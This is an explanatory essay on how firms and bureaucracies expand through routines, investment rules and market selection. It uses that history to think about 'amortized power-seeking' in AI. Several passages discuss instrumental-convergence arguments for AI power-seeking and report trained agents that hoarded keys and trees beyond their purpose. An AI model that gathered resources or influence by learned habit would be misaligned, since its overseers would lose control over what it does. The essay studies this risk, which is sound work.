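# How Firms and Bureaucracies Expand by Routine, and What This Suggests About Power-Seeking AI

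## How can an organisation seek power without planning to?

Firms and government agencies often end up with more money, staff and influence over other people's affairs than anyone inside them set out to get. Many explanations from economists and organisational researchers are based on habit. An organisation repeats what worked before, and some of what worked before makes it bigger. Researchers who study AI risk worry that an AI system might similarly gather resources and influence out of learned habit, without planning to.

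A hypothetical but ordinary firm makes industrial pumps with two crews of 50 people, each building 50 pumps a week. The founder once lost customers who had waited more than ten weeks for delivery, so she made it a rule to hire another crew whenever the order book holds more than eight weeks' work. Orders now come in at 110 a week against an output of 100, so the backlog grows by ten pumps a week until it passes 800, which is eight weeks' work. The production manager hires a third crew. Output rises to 150 a week, the waiting time falls to a little over five weeks, and buyers tired of waiting for rival makers switch to the firm. Once orders reach 160 a week, the backlog grows again. When it passes 1,200 pumps, the manager hires a fourth crew, which doubles the firm to 200 people without anyone having chosen that size.

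Power here means control over resources and decisions that would be useful for many different ends. A bigger credit line, and a foundry that plans its week around the firm's castings, would help the owner whether she wanted to sell more pumps, fight off a rival or get a road moved. But an organisation can grow without gaining much power. If an agency's budget doubles but the law reserves every pound for pension payments, the agency has hardly any more freedom to choose what it does.

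A few other terms recur in this literature. A routine is a repeated pattern of action that several members of an organisation carry out: the sales clerk counts the orders, the production manager asks for a crew, the personnel office advertises. A standard operating procedure is a routine that someone has set down as an explicit rule, as the founder did. Slack is the resources an organisation holds beyond the minimum its present output needs. If orders stay at 160 a week while four crews can build 200 pumps, then once the backlog has gone the firm has about 40 people more than it needs, and the rule doesn't cover what to do with them because it covers only hiring. A bureau is a public agency that receives a total budget from a sponsor (a legislature or a ministry) in return for its output, and does not sell that output by the unit. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) treats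 the American Department of Defense as a pure case, and the Post Office and most hospitals as mixed cases because they sell part of what they produce.

### Deciding afresh and deciding by rule

Machine-learning researchers have a pair of terms that fits the pump firm well. Direct optimisation is choosing an action by comparing options against a goal at the moment of choice. Write $x$ for the situation, $A$ for the set of available actions and $V(a,x)$ for how well action $a$ serves the goal in that situation. A direct optimiser computes

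$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(a,x),$$

that is, it looks for the action with the highest value. A chess program that searches ahead works this way. If each position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means comparing 810,000 lines of play, and the work starts over at the next turn.

Amortized optimisation is acting on a stored response that earlier optimisation, learning or selection produced, without working the problem out again. It has two stages. In the first, somebody (or some process) collects past situations $x_i$ with responses $a_i$ that turned out well, and fits a function $f$ with adjustable settings $\phi$ so that its answers come as close to those responses as possible:

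$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $L$ measures the error. In the second stage the decision-maker just computes $f_{\phi^*}(x)$ and acts on it. The value function $V$ does not appear in that step at all. Whatever the goal was, it did its work earlier, when it settled which past responses counted as good. Nothing here requires a neural network. In the pump firm the function is "hire if the backlog exceeds $\phi$ weeks", and the whole of the founder's experience has shrunk to the number eight.

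The term comes from spreading an initial cost over many later uses. Suppose managers need 20 working days to study properly whether to hire, but only half a day to apply a rule that took 60 days to work out. After three decisions, the rule has taken 61.5 days in total, against 60 for fresh studies; after four, it has taken 62 against 80. Rules therefore save time when the same sort of decision keeps coming back. Fresh deliberation is worthwhile for decisions that are rare or unlike earlier ones, provided that the options are few enough to compare and the future is steady enough to forecast.

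Most real decision-makers both plan and rely on what they have already learned. Strong game-playing programs use learned guesses about which moves look promising to narrow their search. People tend to act from habit when a task is familiar or they are tired, and to plan when it is new and they have the energy. A firm's standing rules can require a planning meeting. So an expansion can be more or less amortized, depending on how much of the thinking people did at the time and how much they inherited.

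A stored response can fail when conditions change. Fitting captures the link between a cue and a good action in past cases, and if that link breaks, the cue still triggers the same action. Suppose pumps become scarce and nervous buyers place each order with three makers, meaning to cancel two. The order book passes eight weeks because of sales that will never happen, and the manager hires a crew. A fresh study might have found the duplicate orders, but the rule does not account for them, and fitting it more closely to the old cases would not change that.

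Learned AI systems fail in the same way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. Placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then stripped new environments of trees. Both kept gathering a resource because gathering had been rewarded during training, so they resemble the pump firm on a small scale. But they were very simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from their mistakes about models trained on most of human writing.

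### From useful to pursued

The usual argument that AI systems will seek power assumes direct optimisation. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, above all resources and survival. An agent that wants to fetch coffee and an agent that wants to make paperclips both fail if someone switches them off, and both would do better with more money. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts survival, resources and information as ways of having power. He makes the claim precise by asking whether an agent with goals drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, would more likely than not have reason to pursue a given means. He finds some truth in the claim, but its use is limited because in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without already knowing something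 about what it wants. The claim is more useful for prediction where an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

Even if power would help with almost any goal, Thorstad stresses, it does not follow that agents will pursue it. He points out that money would serve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophic version of the argument also requires showing that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

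Stored habits can close part of that gap in a different way. Amortized power-seeking means gaining power through rules or habits that survived because they worked, without a present plan to gain it. If taking on resources tends to help, learning and competition will tend to preserve the habits of doing so, and people can keep following those habits without ever thinking about power. The production manager who watches the order book is not maximising expected utility, as Tarsney's agents all do. That would mean choosing whatever promises the best result on average, by his own standards. But expansion must have helped in the cases that shaped the habit. A founder who had nearly gone bankrupt by hiring too fast would have written a different rule.

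### Three sources of the same growth

Two pump factories may each employ 200 people, but their size doesn't show how they grew. At least three different histories can lead to that size.

Expansion can come from deliberate choice, a stored rule or selection. With deliberate choice, an owner compares a firm of 100 people with a firm of 200, prefers the larger, and builds it. The firm above expanded by following a stored rule. Selection makes some routines more common than others because the firms that use them grow, shrink or close at different rates. Suppose a trade has 40 makers of 100 people each, half of them eager to hire and half cautious. If the eager firms grow by 10 per cent a year and the cautious ones shrink by 5 per cent, then after ten years they employ about 259 and 60 people each. The eager way of hiring then covers 81 per cent of the trade's workforce, up from half, although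 no firm has changed its rule or aimed to enlarge the trade.

Selection can explain why a rule is widespread, while the rule itself explains what a manager does on a given morning. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter combined the two explanations in a 1982 book in which routines act as the genes of firms, according to AcaWiki's *An evolutionary theory of economic change*. The comparison with biology has limits. Nelson himself stresses that innovation and selection in economic life are both to a considerable degree purposeful, and often rest on fairly strong knowledge. The founder thought hard when she wrote her rule, and the banker thinks hard about which pump maker deserves a loan. Many expansions will therefore have more than one source, and it is useful to ask how much each contributed.

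### Telling them apart

The best evidence of whether an organisation expands by plan, by rule or through selection comes from a change in incentives. Say the government puts a heavy tax on night work just before the fourth crew, a night crew, is due to start. An owner who had chosen the expansion on its merits would call it off within days. A manager who follows the rule keeps hiring until somebody rewrites the rule. If selection drives the expansion, individual firms may not react at all, and the trade changes over years as the night-working firms lose money. The speed of the reaction can mislead, because a careful planner may keep an unprofitable crew when dismissals are expensive, and a manager following a rule may react quickly if the rule already accounts for wage costs. The test is cleanest when the decision has not yet been made and the rule does not cover the new kind of incentive.

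Documents can also help distinguish these explanations. If an organisation expanded deliberately, there should be a document from before the expansion that gives a target size or a reason for wanting it, and weighs alternatives. If it expanded by following a rule, there will be a manual and a series of separate approvals, each sensible by itself. If selection produced the expansion, no single firm's files will show it, because the pattern appears only in figures for the whole trade. Few real cases are pure, however. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place real strategies along a continuum between the deliberate and the emergent, where an emergent strategy is a pattern in a stream of decisions that nobody consciously intended. People also write plans after the fact, so a document's date matters as much as its content.

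Intel, the American chip maker, had a rule that factory capacity should go to the products with the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Nobody designed the rule to take Intel out of memory chips, a business in which it had been the first company to succeed. But margins on memory fell as the chips became a commodity, and the rule favoured microprocessors. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports the strategy scholar Robert Burgelman's claim that mid-level managers, by allocating capacity this way, in effect took Intel out of its main memory business in 1983 and 1984, and that top executives endorsed the choice later. Burgelman (2005), in the teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, describes those executives as still facing the question at the end of 1984. A historian who read only the boardroom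 papers would see a deliberate decision and might miss that managers had already shifted factory capacity away from memory.

The case is a limited precedent. It concerns a shift of resources inside a firm, and by 1985 the firm as a whole seemed close to bankruptcy. The middle managers knew which chips they were making, though on Burgelman's account they were not carrying out a plan to leave memory. Intel also gained power deliberately. Lécuyer, drawing on a biography of Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, relates that in 1985 Moore and his fellow executive Andrew Grove decided that Intel alone would make its new 386 microprocessor. Chip makers had until then licensed at least one other producer, so the decision gave Intel control over the price. Growth figures would not distinguish planned gains from unplanned ones. Intel's sales rose from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980, and its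 workforce from 200 to 15,900, which is equally consistent with a grand plan, a good rule or a rising market.

A further sign is that a rule stays in force after its reason has gone. Suppose the pump buyers now sign yearly contracts and happily wait twelve weeks. If the firm still hires when the wait reaches eight, habit is the likely explanation, because someone deciding afresh would see little reason to. That explanation is weaker if someone gains from the rule. A production manager whose salary depends on the number of people under him has a motive to defend the old threshold, and if he does, the rule persists by deliberate choice. Competition may force a firm to drop an outdated rule if it costs enough, but a firm with few rivals can keep one for a long time.

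The phrase "amortized power-seeking" is an interpretation, in machine learning vocabulary, of work on the economics of routines and bureaucracy. Economists in these fields do not use the phrase, and it fits some of their work badly. The clearest example is Niskanen's official. Niskanen expects him to maximise his bureau's total budget because salary, power and patronage all rise with it, which makes him a direct optimiser. He would be an example of amortized power-seeking only if the behaviour had become a fixed rule. For instance, he might ask for last year's budget plus 5 per cent because his predecessor always did, and would keep asking even after the larger budget had stopped benefiting him.

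## What are organisational routines, and what do they store?

Scholars of management have studied rules like the pump firm's since the 1940s, at first as an objection to the textbook theory of the firm. In that theory, a firm behaves like one well-informed person who compares every option and takes the most profitable. Herbert Simon thought nobody could do this, because people have too little information, attention and computing power, a condition he called bounded rationality. So they satisfice, which means they look only until they find an option that is good enough.

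Someone who decides in this way has good reason to keep an answer once she has it. In 1956 Simon and two colleagues published a study of one firm, for which an observer had followed the executives for several months. According to *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1995), they distinguished decisions that recur in the same form, such as the size of a production lot, and can be settled by a fixed method, from decisions about the whole direction of the firm, which start out so vague that people must search for options before they can compare any. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the fixed methods as standard operating procedures. They meant rules for doing a task, forms for records and reports, and rules for drawing up a plan.

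The Carnegie researchers insisted on watching firms at work. They found that managers in large firms set prices, output and inputs by following standard procedures and bargaining locally, within policies that came from higher up, rather than by working out the best choice case by case (Winter, 2016, *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*). Winter doesn't regard this as bad management, because the people at the top, where the profit motive is probably strongest, may be wise to leave daily operations on "automatic pilot" while they attend to other things. Simon himself later remarked that setting up such rules is a rational decision. In this early version of the idea, routines were rules that some people had carefully worked out for others to follow.

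Later writers allowed that rules could come from experience as well as from a drafting session. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines. The pump founder's eight-week figure would fit this description, since she based it on the customers she had lost.

Sidney Winter came to the subject through his doctoral thesis on whether competition forces firms to behave as if they maximised profit. He gave the firms in his models whatever rules made the mathematics convenient. When he reviewed Cyert and March's book in 1964, he saw that they had the opposite problem, because they described a realistic firm but not the industry around it. He and Richard Nelson put realistic firms into an evolving industry in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

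### Memory, truce and genes

Nelson and Winter begin with individual skill, which they define as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of actions that normally works in its usual setting. Much of the knowledge in a skill is tacit, an idea they took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. A routine is the organisation's counterpart of a skill, and Nelson and Winter make three claims about it.

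The first is that routines are an organisation's memory. Organisations remember largely by doing. In the pump firm, the sales clerk knows when to send her count of orders, the production manager knows what to do with it, and the personnel office recognises his request. Each person remembers one part and the signal that calls for it. The firm could carry on hiring as before without the founder's notes, but if the staff all left, a newcomer with the notes would have a hard time making it run. This kind of memory preserves what to do and when, but the reason can easily be lost, since the clerk's weekly count includes no record of the customers who once walked away.

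Routines also settle conflict. The sales staff would like the firm to hire after four weeks' backlog, because long waits cost them orders, and the finance director would prefer twelve, because wages are due whether or not orders last. Both can accept eight. Nelson and Winter call such an arrangement a truce, and it makes people reluctant to change a routine even when it works poorly, since any proposal to do so may restart the quarrel. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter, 2005) quotes a passage in which the two wrote that routine operation is compatible with slackness, rule-breaking and even sabotage, as long as these occur in the usual way. The members have to be able to predict one another. Winter concedes that the truce metaphor helps to explain why routines last but gives little idea of what they will change into,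 and he says that one has to look at office politics to work that out.

The comparison with genes applies to whole industries. Evolution requires variation and inheritance as well as selection, and routines provide both because they differ between firms and persist within a firm from year to year. Unlike an animal with its genes, though, a firm can change its routines during its lifetime and pass on the changes, so Nelson and Winter readily called their theory Lamarckian. The comparison also requires routines to be fairly rigid. If every firm recalculated its hiring policy each morning, a bank or market that rewarded last year's eager hirers would not be favouring a lasting trait.

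### Which routines make an organisation grow

Nelson and Winter distinguish three levels of routine. Operating routines govern what a firm does day to day with its existing plant and people. Investment rules govern how much its capacity grows or shrinks from one period to the next. Search routines govern how it looks for better ways of doing things, including better investment rules.

The investment rule triggers expansion. In the pump firm, where the backlog grew by ten pumps a week, the eight-week rule would bring in a third crew 80 weeks after the backlog began. With a twelve-week rule, the threshold would be 1,200 pumps and the firm would stay at 100 people for 120 weeks. Operating routines still matter, because they determine the figures the rule is applied to. If each crew found a way to build 55 pumps a week instead of 50, enough for the 110 orders coming in, the backlog would never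 grow and the firm would hire nobody under the same hiring rule.

Search starts when something goes wrong. Winter describes large organisations as having layers of routine, in which each layer watches for trouble in the one below and either fixes it or passes it up, if necessary as far as the chief executive. If the obvious remedies fail, people search more widely. Managers may therefore never examine a rule that causes no losses or complaints. Expansion often feels like success while it is happening, so they can easily overlook the rule behind it.

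Searching can itself become a routine. Winter's example is Intel, which brought out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months for decades. Each generation was new, but the people at Intel had been through most of the process before. This routine is expensive because the firm must keep specialists and equipment solely for making changes, and it pays for them out of sales of the current generation. Winter therefore thinks this ability tends to be found in fairly large firms.

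Becker and colleagues propose that an organisation has not really changed so long as the same familiar routines continue to guide it. A restaurant that cooks forty steaks on Friday and ten on Monday is the same restaurant. By that definition, the pump firm also stayed the same when it grew from 100 people to 200, though its banker and its foundry would have noticed a difference. An organisation with stable routines may therefore still be gaining a good deal of power.

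### The card game

Nelson and Winter supposed that a group can store a way of acting. The best-known laboratory test of this idea is reported in Cohen and Bacdayan's *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). Pairs of people played a computer card game in which they had to cooperate but could not tell each other their plans.

The game uses the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit, say hearts and clubs. Each of the two partners holds one card. The other four lie on the board, two face down and two face up, with one of the face-up cards on a spot called the target. Each player sees only three of the six cards, so the other three could be in any of six arrangements. The partners take turns either swapping their card for one on the board or passing, and they aim to get the two of hearts onto the target. One partner, the Colourkeeper, may swap with the target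 only if the new card has the same colour as the old one, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if it has the same number.

Egidi reran the experiment with 32 pairs. Each pair played the same 40 deals and earned more the faster it finished. In one deal, the three of clubs was on the target, the Colourkeeper held the two of hearts, and the two of clubs lay face up. Five pairs solved it in four moves. The Colourkeeper swapped the two of hearts, the card the pair needed on the target, for the two of clubs, and the Numberkeeper picked up the two of hearts. The Colourkeeper then put the two of clubs on the target, which kept the colour the same, and the Numberkeeper replaced it with the two of hearts, which kept the number the same. Six other pairs took five moves, using the three of hearts as the intermediate card. One pair made 20 moves without solving the deal.

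Several kinds of deal allow both routes, and Egidi counts a pair as routinised if it finds one of them and then uses it whenever a similar deal comes up. He concluded that players remembered a few personal rules of the form "if the board looks like this, do that", explored only part of what the game allowed, and rebuilt the sequence of moves each time, because there were far too many sequences to memorise. Neither partner needed to know as much as a supervisor planning the best play for both would have. Egidi uses a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek to say that the result can be understood as if it followed a single plan, "although nobody has planned it".

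In the original experiment, the pairs developed interlocking patterns of play and became faster with practice. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, explains that this was partly because experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew their partner was about to make. Cohen and Bacdayan argued that each player stored their part in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is separate from memory for facts. Procedural memory works quickly and fades slowly, and people find it hard to put its contents into words.

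Pairs who had become fast at one version of the game were slow to adapt when the experimenters changed it. Winter thinks this is the most telling result, because the players' skill depended on how the task looked and not on its logical structure. A perfectly rational player who had mastered a game would play just as well if somebody relabelled the cards. Cohen adds that people sometimes start a practised routine in the wrong situation, and he retells a story from Graham Allison's history of the Cuban missile crisis. A shipload of Soviet soldiers had orders to land at Havana unnoticed, in civilian clothes. They wore the clothes, but formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

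The experiment is good evidence that two people can store a joint method in their separate memories, but weaker evidence about firms. The partners shared one payoff, so they had nothing to fight over and needed no truce. Both also knew throughout where the two of hearts was supposed to go, so they remained aware of the goal even though they may have stopped thinking about how to reach it.

### The rule on paper and the rule in use

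A company's manual is a poor guide to what the company does. Winter distinguishes the nominal routine, the prescribed procedure, from the true routine, the pattern of behaviour that actually repeats. He notes that people jokingly use "standard operating procedure" for the sort of mess they always make.

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland built a theory on a related distinction in a 2003 article. They argued that every routine has an ostensive aspect, the general idea of it that participants have in mind, and a performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. Anyone in the pump firm could describe the ostensive side of hiring: count the orders, ask for a crew, advertise, interview, train. No round of hiring goes exactly like that. One spring the personnel office can't find welders and takes apprentices instead. The apprentices do well, and by the third time, taking apprentices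 has become part of how the firm hires. The participants' idea of the routine guides their actions, which gradually alter it, so a routine can be a source of change even if no manager orders any.

This was partly a shift of emphasis. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that some earlier writers who compared routines to computer programs had also said that routines adapt. But the newer work shows in much more detail how little a written rule determines what people do. Becker and colleagues cite research on ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. French firms that adopted it reproduced their existing chains of authority, while in German firms it strengthened the independence of skilled workers. They also describe a small food company that wrote down its working practices to impress possible buyers. This unsettled the old ways of working, and some staff resisted.

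Such drift can speed up expansion or slow it down. If the production manager stops counting orders from buyers he distrusts, the eight-week rule in the manual stays the same but the firm hires later. If he starts counting enquiries as orders, it hires sooner. So it is risky to predict a stored rule's effect from its wording or from how it worked ten years ago.

### Does the idea leave out the people?

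The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, think the literature went wrong in 1982 with Nelson and Winter. They argue that Simon, March and Cyert explained organisations through the choices of individuals, and that the procedures they described were explicit rules somebody had designed. Nelson and Winter instead made the routine a property of the group, partly hidden and partly unplanned, and treated it as a basic cause.

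Part of Felin and Foss's complaint is that scholars have used "routine" to mean different things: a person's habits of thought, a person's visible habits, a group's shared way of thinking and a group's visible pattern of interaction. Some have defined routines as "ways of doing things". Felin and Foss say that once the word also covers strategies, memories and incentives, a firm's routines are hard to distinguish from the firm itself. It then becomes easy to attribute a company's success to its routines without explaining what caused it.

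They also ask where routines come from, and suspect that the answer will usually involve particular people. Gifted scientists try to join the best laboratories, so a laboratory's steady run of discoveries may mostly reflect the people it attracts rather than its research routines. The same could be true of expansion. If ambitious managers seek out growing firms, those firms may grow because of their managers' ambition, and the hiring rule may be little more than the procedure those managers use to request staff.

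Winter agrees with some of this. In 2003 he said that the origin of routines deserved "vastly more attention", and in 2016 he granted that the 1982 book only sketched its account of individuals. He thinks it is much harder to explain how people's separate skills combine in a complex performance than how an existing routine keeps going. But he denies that the individual is missing. The 1982 book has a chapter on individual skill, and later psychology has tended to support it. People as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes them, with both fast, practised thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, could well carry routines. Winter suggests that critics who ask for individual foundations too often picture a person who calculates, when they could start from a person with habits. He also thinks that ignorance about large organisations is more serious than ignorance about individuals.

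Cohen, following Simon, gives a simpler argument for treating routine as something distinct, using the same reasoning as the night-work tax test. If a routine were only the sum of many people choosing what is best for them, it would change as soon as circumstances did, but routines notoriously resist change. The argument is strong but not decisive, since people who calculate carefully may also resist a change that would eliminate their jobs. Cohen sees habit and deliberate choice as complementary parts of the theory, and he allows that "routine" may turn out to be the wrong name.

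Felin and Foss are right that growth alone is not evidence of a routine for growing. A researcher should be able to state the cue, the response and the people involved before looking at the results, and should check whether the pattern survives when those people leave. The pump firm's rule would pass this test if three production managers in a row all hired at eight weeks, even though some wanted a larger firm and others did not. If only those who wanted a larger firm did so, their preferences would explain the hiring. Critics and defenders could both accept this test without settling whether groups or individuals are more real.

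### Can a routine hold a strategy that nobody is pursuing?

In a limited sense, a routine can store a strategy. A firm that adds capacity whenever customers have to wait is doing what a growth strategist might advise, and it can keep doing so after the strategist has retired and her successors have forgotten her reasons. The card players show how this is possible, since each of them knew only part of a method that worked as a whole, and knew it in a form that people find hard to explain.

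However, the routine stores only a cue and a response, not a desire to grow. If the bank refuses to finance a fifth crew, an owner who wants a bigger firm will try another bank, sell shares or buy a rival, but a manager who is only following the hiring rule will report that there is no money. To get around an obstacle, the firm needs either a person who cares about the result or a search routine that already covers obstacles of that kind. Intel's practice of renewing its products shows that such routines can achieve a lot, but mostly by repeating the kinds of work people in the firm have done before.

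The people who carry out a routine also have their own aims. Becker and colleagues stress that members support it only as long as it protects their interests, gives them standing or makes sense to them. Perhaps nobody in the pump firm is trying to make it grow, but the clerk wants to keep her job, the finance director wants to avoid another argument about the threshold, and the production manager wants his pumps out on time. The routine stops if those motives disappear, however well it worked before.

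## Does competition favour routines that make firms grow?

The pump firm's hiring rule lasts only as long as its staff follow it. But if firms that hire eagerly outgrow the rest, the rule could spread through the trade without anyone promoting it. Around 1950, some economists used this kind of explanation to defend the textbook theory of the firm. Critics had pointed out that managers do not make the calculations it describes, and these economists replied that competition would make the theory roughly true anyway.

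In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that nobody can aim at maximum profit in an uncertain world. Every course of action has a range of possible results, so if one offers a higher average profit but a bigger risk of loss than another, neither is clearly the maximum. But firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where people will still be driving, even though no driver planned well. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic shifts too, without any driver changing course.

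He applied this to wages. Suppose pay rises and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happened to use little labour now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so after some years the average firm uses less labour. The interviewers could not have learned of this change from the businessmen's answers, even though the answers were accurate.

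Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has prospered for a century may owe its success to the same kind of luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started out.

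In 1953 Milton Friedman made a bolder claim than Alchian. He wrote that when a firm's behaviour happens to match that of a well-informed maximiser, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999). He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns. Alchian had claimed only that the better firms among those actually competing would win, and even those firms might be far from the best possible.

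The models in Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) showed, as Winter later summed up, that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. An important one here is that successful firms must actually expand. Friedman's prosperous business acquires the means to expand, but its owner may spend the money on personal luxuries instead. If the most profitable pump maker in the country stays at 100 people for 30 years, its way of working covers no more of the trade at the end than at the beginning. The firm must also still be using the profitable rule when it expands. So selection needs two kinds of routine in the same firm, one that brings in profit and another that turns profit into capacity.

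### A simulated industry

Nelson and Winter put both kinds into the computer simulations in their 1982 book. The models use Markov processes, according to the book's abstract, which means that the state of the industry in one period, together with chance, determines its state in the next. In the best-known version, firm $i$ starts a period with a stock of capital $K_i$ and a technique that yields $A_i$ units of output per unit of capital. It runs at full capacity, so nobody has to choose an output:

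$$Q_i = A_i K_i .$$

The outputs of all the firms add up to a total, and the more there is, the lower the price $P$. If $c$ is the cost of running a unit of capital and $r_i$ is what the firm spends on research per unit, its profit per unit of capital is

$$\pi_i = P A_i - c - r_i .$$

Next, the firms search for better techniques, through innovation or imitation. Success depends on chance, but a firm that spends more on research is more likely to succeed. Successful innovation gives the firm a new technique of random quality, which may be worse than its old one. Successful imitation lets it copy the best technique in use in the industry. The firm then keeps the most productive technique available to it.

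Last comes the investment rule. A fraction $\delta$ of the capital wears out, and the firm adds new capital at a rate $I_i$:

$$K_i(t+1) = (1 - \delta + I_i)\,K_i(t) .$$

The firm's investment rate rises with the margin between price and unit cost. It can also depend on the firm's market share, because a large firm that expands pushes down the price of its own goods. Profit and borrowing limit how much the firm can invest. The next period begins with the new capital and techniques in place.

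A simplified run with two firms shows how this works. Each has 100 units of capital, but one makes 1.0 pump per unit each year and the other makes 1.2. Running a unit costs £900 a year, including research. Buyers spend £220,000 a year on pumps however many there are, so the first year's 220 pumps sell for £1,000 each, and the firms earn £100 and £300 per unit of capital. Suppose that, after replacing worn-out equipment, each firm grows by 5 per cent for every £100 it earns per unit. They now have 105 and 115 units, output rises to 243 pumps, and the price drops to about £905. The weaker firm barely breaks even, while the stronger grows by another 9 per cent. In the third year the price falls to £859. The weaker firm works as well as it did before, but it now loses about £41 per unit of capital because its rival's growth has pushed the price below the £900 it spends to make each pump.

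Both firms in this example apply an investment rule to last year's figures without comparing possible futures, and the industry becomes more concentrated. How concentrated it becomes depends on the rule. Nelson and Winter found more concentration in runs where large firms invested aggressively than in runs where they held back to protect the price. A habit of restraint in the leading firm can therefore help its rivals survive.

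### What a small difference in growth can do

The arithmetic of selection fits in one line. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of the industry and $g_i$ its growth rate. The average growth rate, weighted by size, is $\bar g = \sum_j s_j g_j$, and the share changes according to the replicator equation, which biologists use in the same form for competing types of organism:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,(g_i - \bar g) .$$

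A firm gains share when it grows faster than the average, so it can grow and still lose share. At the same growth rate, a larger firm gains more share in a year.

Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows at 5 per cent a year and the other at 2. Their average growth rate is 3.5 per cent, and the faster firm at first gains about three quarters of a percentage point of market share a year, which its managers might not notice. After 50 years, the faster firm is 11.5 times its original size and the other is 2.7 times. Their shares are about 81 and 19 per cent, though neither firm planned to dominate the other. The industry's average growth rate has risen to about 4.4 per cent because the faster firm now makes up more of the industry.

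The result depends on the difference lasting for 50 years. Suppose a coin toss decides each year which firm grows at 5 per cent and which at 2. The yearly gap is as large as before, but a typical split after 50 years is only about 55 to 45, and either firm may be ahead. Selection needs a stable difference between firms, so the comparison with genes holds only if routines are fairly rigid.

### Do profit maximisers survive?

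Dutta and Radner study a model where firms can go bankrupt, and prove nearly the opposite of Friedman's expectation that the firms that survive selection would be those that maximise profit. An entrepreneur raises money from investors, spends part of it on starting up and keeps the rest, $y$, as the firm's liquid capital. The firm's earnings then vary randomly around a positive average. She can choose among activities with different average earnings and risks, but none is riskless. She can pay money out of the firm at any time but cannot put any back, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

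The model also assumes diminishing returns, in the sense that an extra pound kept in the firm raises its best expected earnings by less than the market rate of interest. And it takes profit to mean what the firm pays out. If $W(t)$ is the total of payments up to time $t$, $r$ the interest rate and $T$ the date of failure, a profit maximiser seeks the largest value of

$$E\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dW(t) .$$

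If Dutta and Radner had measured profit by earnings instead, the best policy would have been never to pay anything out, because that keeps the firm alive longest.

Under these assumptions, and a technical one about smoothness, the best policy depends on a critical level of capital, $b^*$. The entrepreneur pays out nothing until capital exceeds $b^*$, then pays out the whole excess at once. When capital is near zero, she chooses her activities as cautiously as someone interested only in survival. But investors gain more from receiving the money above $b^*$ than from leaving it in the firm as insurance. The firm's capital therefore never rises above $b^*$, and a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it is bound to come. Dutta and Radner show that the firm fails with probability 1, and that the expected time to failure is finite whatever capital it starts with.

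Other policies can last forever. If the firm has average earnings of $m$ a year with variance $s$, and pays out a steady amount $w$ that is less than $m$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the firm never fails}) = 1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s} .$$

Suppose a pump maker earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Their formulas put the maximiser's ceiling at about £8.4 million. A rival that starts with the same £8.4 million and pays out £800,000 a year has a 57 per cent chance of never failing. If it pays out only £500,000 a year, the chance rises to 88 per cent. This safety makes the rival less valuable to investors. The maximising firm is worth £20 million to them, while the rival paying out £800,000 a year is worth only about £13.4 million.

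Such a firm can still attract investors if productivity varies from firm to firm. The market return then settles at what the weakest of the funded firms can offer, so a more productive firm can match it and still have a surplus, which its entrepreneur may leave in the business. Investors would refuse to fund such a firm if all the best firms were equally productive and there were enough of them to use up the available capital. As long as each new generation includes some firms that retain their surplus, the survivors among them accumulate, while the maximisers keep failing and new ones enter only at a constant rate. The maximisers' share of all surviving firms therefore tends to zero.

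That long run may take centuries to arrive. With the figures above, a maximising firm that starts with a full reserve can expect to last about 121 years. If entrepreneurs founded ten such firms every year and only one that would survive forever, about 1,200 maximisers would be alive at any time, and the permanent survivors would take about 1,200 years to match that number. Counting firms can also mislead us about which kind holds more wealth. Dutta and Radner mention another model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim at survival come to outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth.

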